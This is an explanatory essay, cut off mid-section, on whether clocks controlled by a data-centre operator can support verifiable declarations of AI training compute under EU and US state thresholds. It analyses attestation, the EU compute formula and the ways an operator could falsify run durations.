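# Can a Clock the Operator Controls Support Verifiable Declarations of AI Training Compute?

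## Compute declarations, attestation and how a computer keeps time

A compute declaration is a developer's statement to an outside party of how much computation a training run used. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. A run's training compute is the total number of these operations. Developers train AI on accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, that perform these operations. The largest runs use a great many accelerators at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example.

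Suppose a developer supports its declaration with a signed record from the hardware. The record lists 20,000 accelerators by serial number and gives March 1 and May 30 as the start and end dates of their work on the run. A verifier (the regulator, auditor or treaty partner who must decide whether to believe the declaration) checks the signature and finds it genuine. But the dates came from a clock inside the developer's machines. The developer here is also the operator, the party that owns or runs the machines and has physical, software and network access to them. The record could give May 30 as the end date and still have a valid signature even if the run continued until June 20.

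### Why laws count operations

Regulators became interested in training compute because it has tracked what AI models can do. O'Gara and colleagues point to the "scaling laws", the regular mathematical relation between a model's performance and the compute, data and parameters used to train it. Developers have increased training compute in line with that relation, and the compute in the largest runs grew more than fourfold each year over the decade before their report. GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much compute as the first GPT model, from 2018.

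Compute also has practical advantages as a target for regulation, which Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviews in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed hardware controls. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and operations can be counted, unlike the quality of an algorithm. Ansari notes that training data, algorithms and finished models lack this combination of properties. The rules can also be narrow, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

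Training compute remains a proxy for risk. A legal threshold assumes that someone can measure or reliably report the compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. Ansari considers all three assumptions problematic. The second and third concern where a legislature should set the threshold. A trustworthy clock could help only with the first, which concerns a verifier examining a record.

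### Thresholds and reporting duties in late 2026

Europe has the lower threshold. Ansari explains that under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and falls into the Act's systemic-risk class. Its provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, in addition to the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but gives no formula for doing so.

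Two American states set the threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), approved by the governor on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure. New York's governor signed the original law on December 19, 2025 and a set of amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date still listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* when its editors checked the entry on November 10, 2026.

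Both state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The work that counts may therefore take place in several periods, months apart and perhaps on different machines. Even a perfect record of the first period could put a developer below the threshold when the full total is above it. Both laws also cover a developer who has begun training and intends to pass the threshold, and a log of past chip activity cannot establish what the developer intends.

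California and New York do not require developers to disclose a compute figure, at least not in the main public document, the transparency report. A developer must publish this report before or when it releases a frontier model, giving the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and similar details. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. Compute determines which developers the laws cover, and each developer calculates its own total. New York could require more by regulation, because its law lets the new office that will administer it consider additional reporting requirements.

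The US federal government required the figure for a time. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and placed a separate duty on cloud providers that hosted very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026). Under a newer order from June 2026, agencies will decide what counts as a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). That threshold does not depend on a developer's operation count.

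Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the EU, US and UK regimes all depended on compute figures that developers report themselves (the UK relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute). None had an independent technical mechanism to confirm that a reported total was accurate, that a developer had disclosed every relevant run, or that nobody had avoided a threshold by, for instance, spreading training across reporting boundaries. For the US, the finding is now historical because the order that required reporting has been revoked. Ansari credits that order with showing that compute reporting is administratively workable, but the accuracy of such reporting when a developer has a reason to mislead remained untested.

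Later developments have added legal pressure but no measurement of compute. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that on August 2, 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. Providers can also be fined for refusing a request for information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named cybersecurity, safety and copyright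 as the subjects of the requests. The threat of a fine gives a provider a reason to answer carefully, but if the office does ask about compute, the figure it receives will still be the provider's own.

The newest candidate for an outside check comes from a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed on dates, including December 31 for hiring an external auditor. The auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The technical controls in that statement concern models that reach into computer systems in unexpected ways.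 None of the five dated commitments listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, mentions compute, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor might still ask for training records, but these commitments give no reason to count on it.

### What a signature establishes

Researchers have proposed that the hardware could supply the missing check. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy specialists, describe mechanisms that would let a developer prove properties of a training run, including how much compute it used, without handing over the model or its data. They also see a use between rivals, because a company or state that suspects others of breaking an agreement has a motive to break it first, and reports that outsiders can verify would weaken that motive.

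Most such proposals build on attestation, in which a device uses a key held inside it to sign a statement about its identity, software or measurements. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to recognise the chip's signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce.

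Next, the chip measures the software it loads at startup by computing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The statement can also include other values, such as a serial number, a configuration setting, a counter reading or a date.

The verifier then sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The verifier traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, checks the signature against the exact contents, confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the software fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, the verifier has good grounds to believe that a genuine chip running known software signed this exact statement after the nonce was sent. This conclusion is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its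 key, and O'Gara and colleagues list defence against physical tampering, possibly by state-level attackers, as an open problem.

None of these checks can show that a measured value was true when the chip signed it. The signature protects the value from later alteration, whether or not the value is true. If software elsewhere in the machine supplied the date May 30, the chip signs May 30. A nonce does not help, because it dates only the signature, not the events in the record. If the verifier sends a nonce on June 25, the reply proves that the chip signed on or after June 25 by the verifier's clock, but it does not show whether the training ended on May 30 or June 20.

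The chip can supply some of the values in a record itself. It holds its own serial number, computes the software fingerprint, and can count its own cycles with an on-chip circuit. But no circuit can work out the calendar date by itself, so someone has to supply it from outside at least once, and something has to keep it up to date afterwards.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A program inside a TEE can assemble the training record, and attestation can show the verifier exactly which program did so. This makes it much harder for the operator's staff to edit the record while the program is writing it. But the program still needs a source for the time, and if it uses the ordinary system clock, the TEE protects that value only from the moment it arrives.

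### From a quartz crystal to a calendar date

The clock that supplies a timestamp is a chain of physical and software parts. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of clock security by Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), describes the chain from the bottom up.

The lowest layer of a computer's timekeeping is an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, which produces a signal that repeats at a nearly fixed frequency. A hardware counter adds one for every cycle of the signal, starting when the machine powers up. If the counter runs at one billion cycles a second, a reading of 7.2 trillion means that the machine has been on for 7,200 seconds, or two hours. The reading doesn't give the date or time of day, and a machine switched on at another moment will show a different number.

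Software turns the count into a date. For this it needs the frequency of the signal and, at one known reading of the counter, the correct time from an outside source. The result is the local clock:

$$\text{local time} = T_0 + \frac{N - N_0}{f}$$

Here $N$ is the counter's current reading, $f$ is the frequency the software assumes, and $T_0$ is the time the outside source gave when the counter stood at $N_0$. If a server supplied 09:00:00 at a reading of 7.2 trillion, then at 10.8 trillion the counter has advanced 3.6 trillion cycles, or 3,600 seconds, and the local clock shows 10:00:00. In practice, the operating system updates its stored time at short regular intervals called ticks. When a program requests a timestamp between ticks, the system reads the counter and adds the time elapsed since the last tick.

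Temperature alone changes a crystal's frequency, so a local clock drifts from true time and the machine has to compare it periodically with an outside reference, a process called synchronisation. Nasrullah and Anwar list the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the Precision Time Protocol and a newer system named Huygens as the usual means of synchronising clocks in data centres, used with temperature-compensated crystals.

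These protocols exchange messages in both directions. The machine notes the time $t_1$ on its own clock when it sends a request. The server notes its own time when the request arrives ($t_2$) and when the reply leaves ($t_3$), and the machine notes the arrival of the reply ($t_4$). NTP then estimates the gap between the two clocks as

$$\frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

Suppose the machine's clock is five seconds slow and each message takes a tenth of a second. The machine sends at 100.0 by its own clock; the server receives at 105.1 and replies at 105.2; the reply arrives at 100.3 by the machine's clock. The formula gives $(5.1 + 4.9)/2 = 5.0$ seconds, which is correct because the two journeys took equally long, but the machine cannot confirm that from the four numbers alone. With GPS, satellites broadcast the time and receivers only listen. In both cases, any unnoticed delay in the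 time message's journey becomes an error in the clock.

Nasrullah and Anwar list four properties of an ideal clock: it always moves forward, runs at a constant rate, matches the reference clock's rate, and counts from the same starting date as the reference. Two quantities, offset and rate, describe most departures from this ideal. Offset is how far a clock is from the reference time at a given moment. Rate is how fast the clock runs relative to the reference, and Nasrullah and Anwar call the error in it "skew". In the formula for local time, a wrong $T_0$ produces an offset, and a wrong $f$ produces a wrong rate.

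The two affect a training record differently. A clock that is ten minutes fast throughout the run but ticks at the correct rate records both the start and the end as ten minutes later than they were, so it still measures the run from March 1 to May 30 as 90 days. A clock that is correct on March 1 but runs 1% slow advances only 89.1 days over the same period. The record is then nearly 22 hours short, and any estimate of compute that multiplies the chips' speed by their running time is also 1% lower.

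Unintentional drift is far smaller than that. A quartz crystal that is off by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary, gains or loses about two and a half minutes in 90 days if nobody corrects it. A verifier can ignore an error of that size in a compute declaration. In the June 20 case from the beginning, the clock would have to run about 19% slow throughout to show 90 days for a run that lasted 111, or else go back 21 days at some point, which breaks the rule that a clock only moves forward. Either way, the local clock would be three weeks behind the verifier's on the day training stopped, and comparing it with any outside clock that day would expose the gap.

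## What the timestamp has to prove

How much harm a wrong clock does depends on what the verifier needs the time for. In a compute declaration, the verifier can use it to measure the length of a run, place the run in a reporting period, check that a record is fresh, put records in order, and check that the operator has not counted the same chip-hours twice (a chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour). Some of these uses require elapsed time, some require calendar time, and some require only the order of events, which a chip can establish without a clock.

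### Length, date, freshness, order and double counting

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of research questions, includes the aim of letting developers verify which chips trained a model and for how long. To measure the length of a run, a clock must run at the right rate, but it can be ahead or behind by a constant amount. The start and end times alone may still overstate how long the chips worked. If the cluster stood idle for a week while engineers replaced faulty equipment, they would overstate it by a week, so the record has to include the interruption.

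*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how states could verify AI agreements, notes that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of FLOP or as a processing speed in FLOP per second. Checking a speed limit also requires elapsed time, because the verifier divides the number of operations by the time they took. A slow clock makes the chips look faster than they were, so an operator trying to stay under a speed limit gains from a fast clock. A slow clock instead helps an operator who wants to understate a total calculated from the run's duration.

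Calendar time matters when a declaration covers a fixed period. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for hardware that can prove facts about its own workloads, gives the example of an operator who runs simulations unrelated to AI and wants a receipt showing that its chips did no AI work "during this particular month". Suppose a cluster is training a model at $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second and its clock is three days slow at the end of June. The work of the first three days of July, about $10^{24}$ FLOP, then appears in the June record. The total across both months is still correct, so the error would not matter for European and American thresholds, which apply to a model's total compute. It would matter under a treaty with monthly reports.

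To check that a record is fresh, the verifier needs to know only the order of events. The nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier's request, and the chip must have signed before its reply arrived, which the verifier can time with its own clock. Without a nonce, an operator could submit April's record again in May, and the signature would still be valid. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar way to check a chip's location, in which a server sends a unique message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Neither check requires the chip to have a clock.

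Order is also enough to show that a base model's training came before its fine-tuning. A date is weak proof of this if the signer can change it. Nasrullah and Anwar describe a person who sets a device's date back before signing a contract, so that the signature seems to predate clauses the person later wants to disown. Changing the date would not affect a sequence number from a counter that can only go up. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using such a counter for chip licences, which are signed permissions to operate. Each licence would include the number of licences before it, and the chip would compare that number with its own counter to detect reused or out-of-order licences. But a counter orders events only on its own chip, so a reading of 500 on one chip and 700 on another does not show which came first.

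Double counting becomes a risk when an operator has to account for everything its chips did. In compute accounting, the operator declares all of its workloads to show that it has not trained a secret model, and the verifier checks whether those workloads add up to the data centre's capacity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator passes if the verified work leaves too little unused capacity for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) pairs this accounting with a search for hidden data centres, because the accounting can include only chips that the verifier knows about.

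An operator with 10,000 accelerators must account for 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. If it submits the same 3.6 million chip-hours of harmless work twice under different names, the totals match, and it can use the other half of the cluster's capacity for undeclared work. The verifier can rule this out by identifying each chip and checking that no two jobs claim the same stretch of its work. Counter readings can mark those stretches as well as times can, so the verifier needs only their order to detect an overlap. Comparing the total with the data centre's capacity also requires knowing the elapsed time, because capacity is speed multiplied by time.

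### The European Commission's formula

Providers in Europe already have an official formula that includes time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on July 18, 2025, have an annex on estimating training compute. In the hardware-based method there, the European Commission (2025) multiplies four quantities:

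$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

$C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, and $L$ is the total time in use, in seconds. $H$ is a chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and $U$ is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, $H$ is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

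Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. Providers must still document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty of the estimate.

One of the annex's examples is a language model whose published description gives 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The calculation does not require a date. It does not require the number of chips either, since 1,000 chips working for 370 hours use as many GPU-hours as 500 chips working for 740 hours.

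The annex's other method needs no clock. For many large language models, the provider can multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model processes) and by six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the result is about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

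In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that regulators compare the two results. They report that the methods usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That comparison could catch a developer who left out nearly all of a run. It would miss the developer who stopped on June 20 and declared May 30, because cutting 111 days to 90 lowers the estimate by only 19%. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot establish fraud, since both figures come from the provider.

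The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires little precision about training time. It has a field for training time in wall clock days (elapsed days) and in hardware days (the number of chips multiplied by the days each ran). Both figures need only one significant figure, so an entry of 90 days could mean anything from 85 to 95. The AI Office can request these figures. For national authorities, the provider only has to choose a range, such as one to three months.

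The code's text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, commits signatories to keeping the documentation as evidence of compliance and protecting it from "unintended alterations". This would help against a corrupted file or a clerical mistake, but it doesn't protect a verifier against a provider who deliberately entered a false duration.

### How much a clock error changes the total

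Take a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

and reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{18}} = 2.5 \text{ million seconds, or about } 28.9 \text{ days.}$$

These are realistic values. According to Erben and colleagues, an H100 has a peak close to $10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak. Most leading runs last longer than this one, usually two to four months.

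An ordinary clock that drifts by 15 microseconds per second would be off by 37.5 seconds at the end of the run. A poor clock that loses three minutes a day would be about 87 minutes, or 0.2%, behind. The compute estimate would also be 0.2% too low, a shortfall of about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

The other inputs can change the total much more than the poor clock can. At 20% utilisation the same cluster would take 57.9 days to reach the threshold, and at 60% it would take 19.3 days. Erben and colleagues note that using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones typically doubles a chip's peak speed. Even routine hardware failures have a larger effect than the clock's error. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 lowered utilisation by about 1%.

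A 5% error in duration causes a 5% error in the compute estimate, which is $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in this example. That error can change the provider's legal duties if the run is close to a threshold. Suppose the cluster trains for 30 days and performs $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A clock that runs 5% slow records 28.5 days, which lowers the estimate to $9.88 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the European threshold. With the clock that loses three minutes a day, the estimate would stay above the threshold.

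Larger errors can do harm even within the 30% margin, which is meant for honest estimates and is a poor test of whether an operator has hidden something. In the June 20 case, 20,000 accelerators at the same speed and utilisation would perform about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the declared 90 days and $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ in the actual 111. The true total is within 30% of the declared one, but the missing three weeks account for about $1.45 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to train a separate model above the European threshold.

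A clock used for compute accounting therefore needs strong protection against deliberate change but little precision. Ordinary drift is small and unrelated to where a threshold lies, whereas an operator who can set the clock can choose the size and direction of the error to their advantage.

Utilisation, one of the formula's inputs, may depend on the same clock. Erben and colleagues describe it as the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, divided by the most it could process per second. If the clock runs 5% slow, the cluster seems to process more tokens per second than it did, and the provider calculates a utilisation of 42.1% when the true value is 40%. The higher utilisation exactly offsets the shorter measured duration, so the total is still correct. A slow clock lowers the estimate only if utilisation comes from somewhere else, such as the 50% that the Commission assumed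 in its H100 example. The errors cancel because the formula counts operations indirectly, which raises the possibility of counting them directly.

### Monotonic counters, secure meters and real-time clocks

O'Gara and colleagues discuss three components that could supply numbers for a training record. They treat all three as needing further work before anyone uses them to govern AI chips.

| Component | What it measures | What happens when power is lost | Main open problems |
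|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter | A total that can only rise, such as operations performed or licences activated | Keeps its stored value | Preventing anyone from lowering the value; saving it correctly when power fails |
| Secure meter | Chip activity, such as arithmetic operations and data transfers | Needs a monotonic counter to preserve a running total | Preventing resets; protecting readings on their way to other parts of the chip |
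| Real-time clock | Calendar date and time | Needs backup power to keep running | Resisting attempts to slow it down, speed it up or change its value |

A monotonic counter has to save its value in memory that survives without power. Flash memory can do this, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot update it after every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the current count in fast memory and copying it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would store enough electricity to make one last copy when the power fails.

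If that last copy failed, an hourly schedule could leave up to an hour of counting unrecorded. For the 10,000 accelerators in the example, an hour's work is about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.14% of the European threshold. One loss would make little difference, but repeated losses would add up, so O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to consider power cuts timed by an adversary.

They also describe a counter that burns a tiny fuse for each increase. Nobody can lower the count by rewriting memory, but a chip that counted frequent events would soon run out of fuses, so the technique suits counting licence activations rather than arithmetic operations.

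Unlike a monotonic counter, which protects a number, a secure meter has to produce the right number from the chip's activity. AI chips already have performance counters that record operations and data movement to help programmers find faults and improve speed, but the user can control and reset them. A secure meter would allow a reset only under agreed conditions, such as when a licence is renewed. O'Gara and colleagues call for research on adapting existing counters, preventing resets and protecting the readings from later manipulation. They suggest that secure meters and a small signing module might be enough to report operation counts without a full TEE.

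The real-time clock is the only one of the three that gives a date. O'Gara and colleagues class it as a form of monotonic counter. One design they consider is a secure counter that rises at a steady rate, with continuous corrections for temperature and pressure. Preventing the clock from running backwards is not enough, because it can still run slow. A clock that advances only 23 hours each day is a full day behind after 24 days.

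Keeping the clock's rate accurate is still a research question. O'Gara and colleagues ask how designers could secure the clock against changes in its surroundings or interference with its power supply. As one possible defence, the chip could delete its private keys when the sensors that correct the clock detect an anomaly. A verifier would then see that the chip could no longer sign records. This would prevent further false timestamps, but a faulty sensor could also disable an honest operator's chip.

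For components that must work continuously, O'Gara and colleagues propose a backup battery inside the protected enclosure that lasts through reboots, shipping and storage. Designers would have to stop anyone from removing it and decide what the chip should do if all power runs out. After a total power loss, a clock needs the correct time from an outside source again, whereas a monotonic counter can resume from its last saved value.

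### What an operation count leaves undated

With a trustworthy meter on each chip, the verifier can calculate the total from readings taken before and after the run. In the worked example, each of the 10,000 accelerators performs $10^{21}$ operations on average. If one chip's meter reads $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ before the run and $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ afterwards, the difference is that chip's contribution. The contributions of all the chips add up to $10^{25}$, whatever the local clock showed. The verifier doesn't need to know the peak speed or the utilisation either.

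The readings have to cover every chip in the run. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an auditor might not be able to determine from one chip's trusted report whether the whole cluster broke a rule, and they call for research on how many chips could report together.

The total does not show when the operations took place. The same $10^{25}$ operations could have taken 29 days or six months, in spring or in autumn, so the verifier cannot check a limit in FLOP per second or assign the work to a reporting period from the total alone. Fresh readings would narrow the dates somewhat. If the verifier collects one on June 1 and another on July 1, the operations counted between them must have taken place in June, but the readings do not show on which days.

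A raw count also does not show what the operations were for, and legal totals depend on that. The European Commission's guidelines generally include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. Providers may leave out model evaluations, recomputation (repeating earlier calculations to save memory), and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results they discard. A meter on the training cluster would count the recomputation but miss the compute used to generate synthetic data on other machines.

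In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator claims a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the chips perform $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ because of recomputation. Under the European rules, the lower figure could be the right one to declare. But if the extra $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations belonged to another job, the operator could still attribute them to recomputation, and the meter readings would be the same.

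Erben and colleagues identify the same weakness in hardware-based estimates generally, which cannot separate operations by purpose. They also note that current tools cannot measure each program's use of a shared GPU. Baker and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is how to predict, from a description of the workload and the cluster, how much of the chips' capacity the work should use. A verifier could narrow the possibilities by learning when each job started and stopped on each chip. But if the local clock is the chips' only source of time, those times will come from the operator's machines.

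## Which parts of the clock the operator controls

A local clock depends on a crystal, a counter, the software that turns the count into a date, and the outside messages that correct it. The operator has access to all four. Nasrullah and Anwar sort the known weaknesses of clocks into hardware, software and network layers, and describe the kinds of error that result. They were concerned with power grids, self-driving vehicles and databases, not AI training, but a compute record relies on the same kind of clock.

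### Jumps, wrong rates and added uncertainty

Nasrullah and Anwar describe three ways a clock can fall short of the ideal. An ideal clock moves only forward, runs at a constant rate, and has the same rate and starting date as the reference.

Time travel is a failure in which the clock jumps. A backward jump breaks the rule that time only moves forward, and a jump in either direction makes the clock differ from the reference date. In the June 20 case, a single backward jump could hide the last three weeks of the run. A forward jump makes a run look longer, which lowers its apparent FLOP per second. This helps an operator who has to stay under a limit on that rate, so a clock that can only move forward would not protect such a limit.

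In time warping, the clock runs at the wrong rate, so the gap between it and the reference grows steadily. An operator could use a slow clock to hide the same three weeks without leaving a jump in its log.

With added uncertainty, the clock's rate fluctuates but is about right in the long run, so each timestamp is reliable only to the nearest second, minute or hour. This hardly affects totals. If every timestamp could be an hour off in either direction, the measured length of a 90-day run would be wrong by at most two hours, or about 0.1%. The uncertainty matters more when the order of events has to be established. Nasrullah and Anwar give the example of a database that cannot order two requests that arrive closer together than the clock's uncertainty. Similarly, if one job on an accelerator seems to end at 14:00 and the next to start at 14:20, but each timestamp could be an hour off, a verifier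 cannot tell whether the operator has counted some of the same chip-hours twice.

### An adversary who starts with full access

Nasrullah and Anwar consider attackers with three types of access to a machine. Most of these attackers must first gain that access, but an operator making a declaration has all three types before the run begins.

| Type of access | How an outsider could gain it | What the operator already has |
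|---|---|---|
| Physical | Entering the site or recruiting an insider | Possession of the machines |
| Privileged software | Exploiting a flaw in the system software, or getting someone to install a malicious driver | Administrator rights |
| Network | Taking over a device between the machine and its time server | Control of the data centre's network |

Much of the security literature is about making it harder for an outsider to take control of a clock (the middle column). According to figures that Nasrullah and Anwar collected, researchers found 1,198 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. Each might give an outsider that control. An operator who repaired all of them could still set the clock.

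Having the operator as the adversary also changes who can see signs of interference. Normally the victim owns the clock and can check the machine's logs for warnings. In a compute declaration, the possible victim is the verifier, who sees only what the operator's systems send out. A warning in a log is useful to the verifier only if the operator cannot delete it.

Recent work on AI governance has begun to treat the operator as an adversary. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signs of GPU activity that an outsider could measure under four assumptions about trust. In the most general case, the verifier can trust neither the host computer nor the GPU, and the two may be colluding. They write that conventional remote attestation fails in this case.

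### Hardware: crystals, power management and shifted counters

Heat changes a crystal's frequency, which makes the clock run at the wrong rate. Nasrullah and Anwar cite research in which a laser did this by warming the crystal, and they note that an insider could do the same without leaving a digital trace. Chip designers have developed sensors that detect lasers, but these monitor the main chip and may miss a beam aimed at the crystal, which is a separate part. Atomic clocks are also sensitive to temperature.

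This is an unlikely way to falsify a compute declaration. Hiding three weeks of a 111-day run would require changing the clock rate by 19% on many machines. Routine synchronisation would also correct the error, unless the outside time was wrong too. A verifier who reads only the logs would still see no direct sign of the change, but physical protection could provide one. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early design document for chips that check their own compliance with rules, calls for a real-time clock covered by tamper detection, so that an attempt to reach the clock would at least be detected.

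Power management is an easier way to cause the same error. Processors save energy by lowering their voltage and frequency when they have little to do. If a counter slows down with the processor and the software still assumes the old frequency, the local clock runs slow. Nasrullah and Anwar warn that someone with privileged access could precisely control the size of this error without being noticed. Newer processors largely remove the problem, because current Intel and Arm designs include counters that tick at a fixed rate whatever the processor is doing. A verifier would therefore want to know which counter the record used.

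A counter that runs at a fixed rate can still give a wrong reading inside a virtual machine. Cloud companies often divide one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and manage them with a program called a hypervisor. To give each virtual machine a consistent view of time, the processor lets the hypervisor add an offset to the counter value before the virtual machine reads it. A wrong offset makes the clock jump. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026), a design for trusted time in TEEs, adds that on Intel processors the hypervisor can also apply a multiplier, and a wrong multiplier changes the clock's rate. In both cases the physical counter is still correct, but every program in the virtual machine, including one that writes a training record, gets the altered value.

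The two papers disagree about whether software can change the physical counter itself. Nasrullah and Anwar write that modern processors protect the counter against direct changes, though Intel's did not before 2011. Bettinger and colleagues write that an operating system can still change the counter's value on recent Intel processors, separately for each core. A verifier should assume that software can change the counter on a given machine until someone shows that it can't.

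Bettinger and colleagues report that Intel's TDX, a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, detects when the hypervisor has offset the machine's counter and raises an error when the machine resumes. A program inside the machine could include that error in its signed record. AMD's equivalent, SecureTSC, prevents the hypervisor from altering a protected machine's counter at all. These protections help the verifier only if the operator has turned them on. How far they can support a trustworthy clock is a question about TEEs in general.

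A separate security chip may not be a better source of time. Many computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and has counters that can only rise. Bettinger and colleagues cite a finding that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that its clock drifts by up to 32.5% in either direction. At the slow extreme, a 111-day run would appear to last 75 days, even though the clock never ran backwards and the signatures on its timestamps were all valid.

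### Software: the right to set the time

Synchronisation works only if the operating system provides an interface for setting the clock. Nasrullah and Anwar count this interface as a weakness because an intruder who gains administrator powers can use it to cause any of the three failures. An operator has access to the same interface as a normal part of running the machine.

Drivers, the programs that control hardware devices, usually run with the same powers as the operating system and can also alter the stored time. A hypervisor can delay the regular ticks that a virtual machine uses to update its clock. Privileged software can also show different times to different programs. Nasrullah and Anwar describe this as a danger to self-driving cars, whose sensors need consistent timestamps. In a data centre, the time shown on an administrator's screen or given to a verifier on request could differ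 from the time in the training record.

Nasrullah and Anwar report no externally visible sign of these changes. An operating system can log changes to its clock, but the administrator who makes the change also controls the log. Measuring the software at startup does not help either, because an unmodified, approved operating system will accept a false date from its administrator.

The remaining check is a direct comparison with the verifier's own clock. Bettinger and colleagues point out that an attacker may run a slow clock and jump to the correct time when another machine is about to compare. To detect this, the verifier would need to see the jump as well as the correct reading, for example in a series of timestamps that the operator could not revise later.

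Counting operations would avoid relying on the clock, but users can reset the performance counters on today's accelerators. Monfared and colleagues write that a privileged host can also forge or suppress them, and that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. An operator who can falsify a run's duration can therefore also falsify its operation count on current hardware.

### Network: false, replayed and missing messages

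A machine that regularly receives the correct time from an outside source should correct a wrong clock rate or an unwanted jump, but the messages carrying that time reach the machine through the operator's network.

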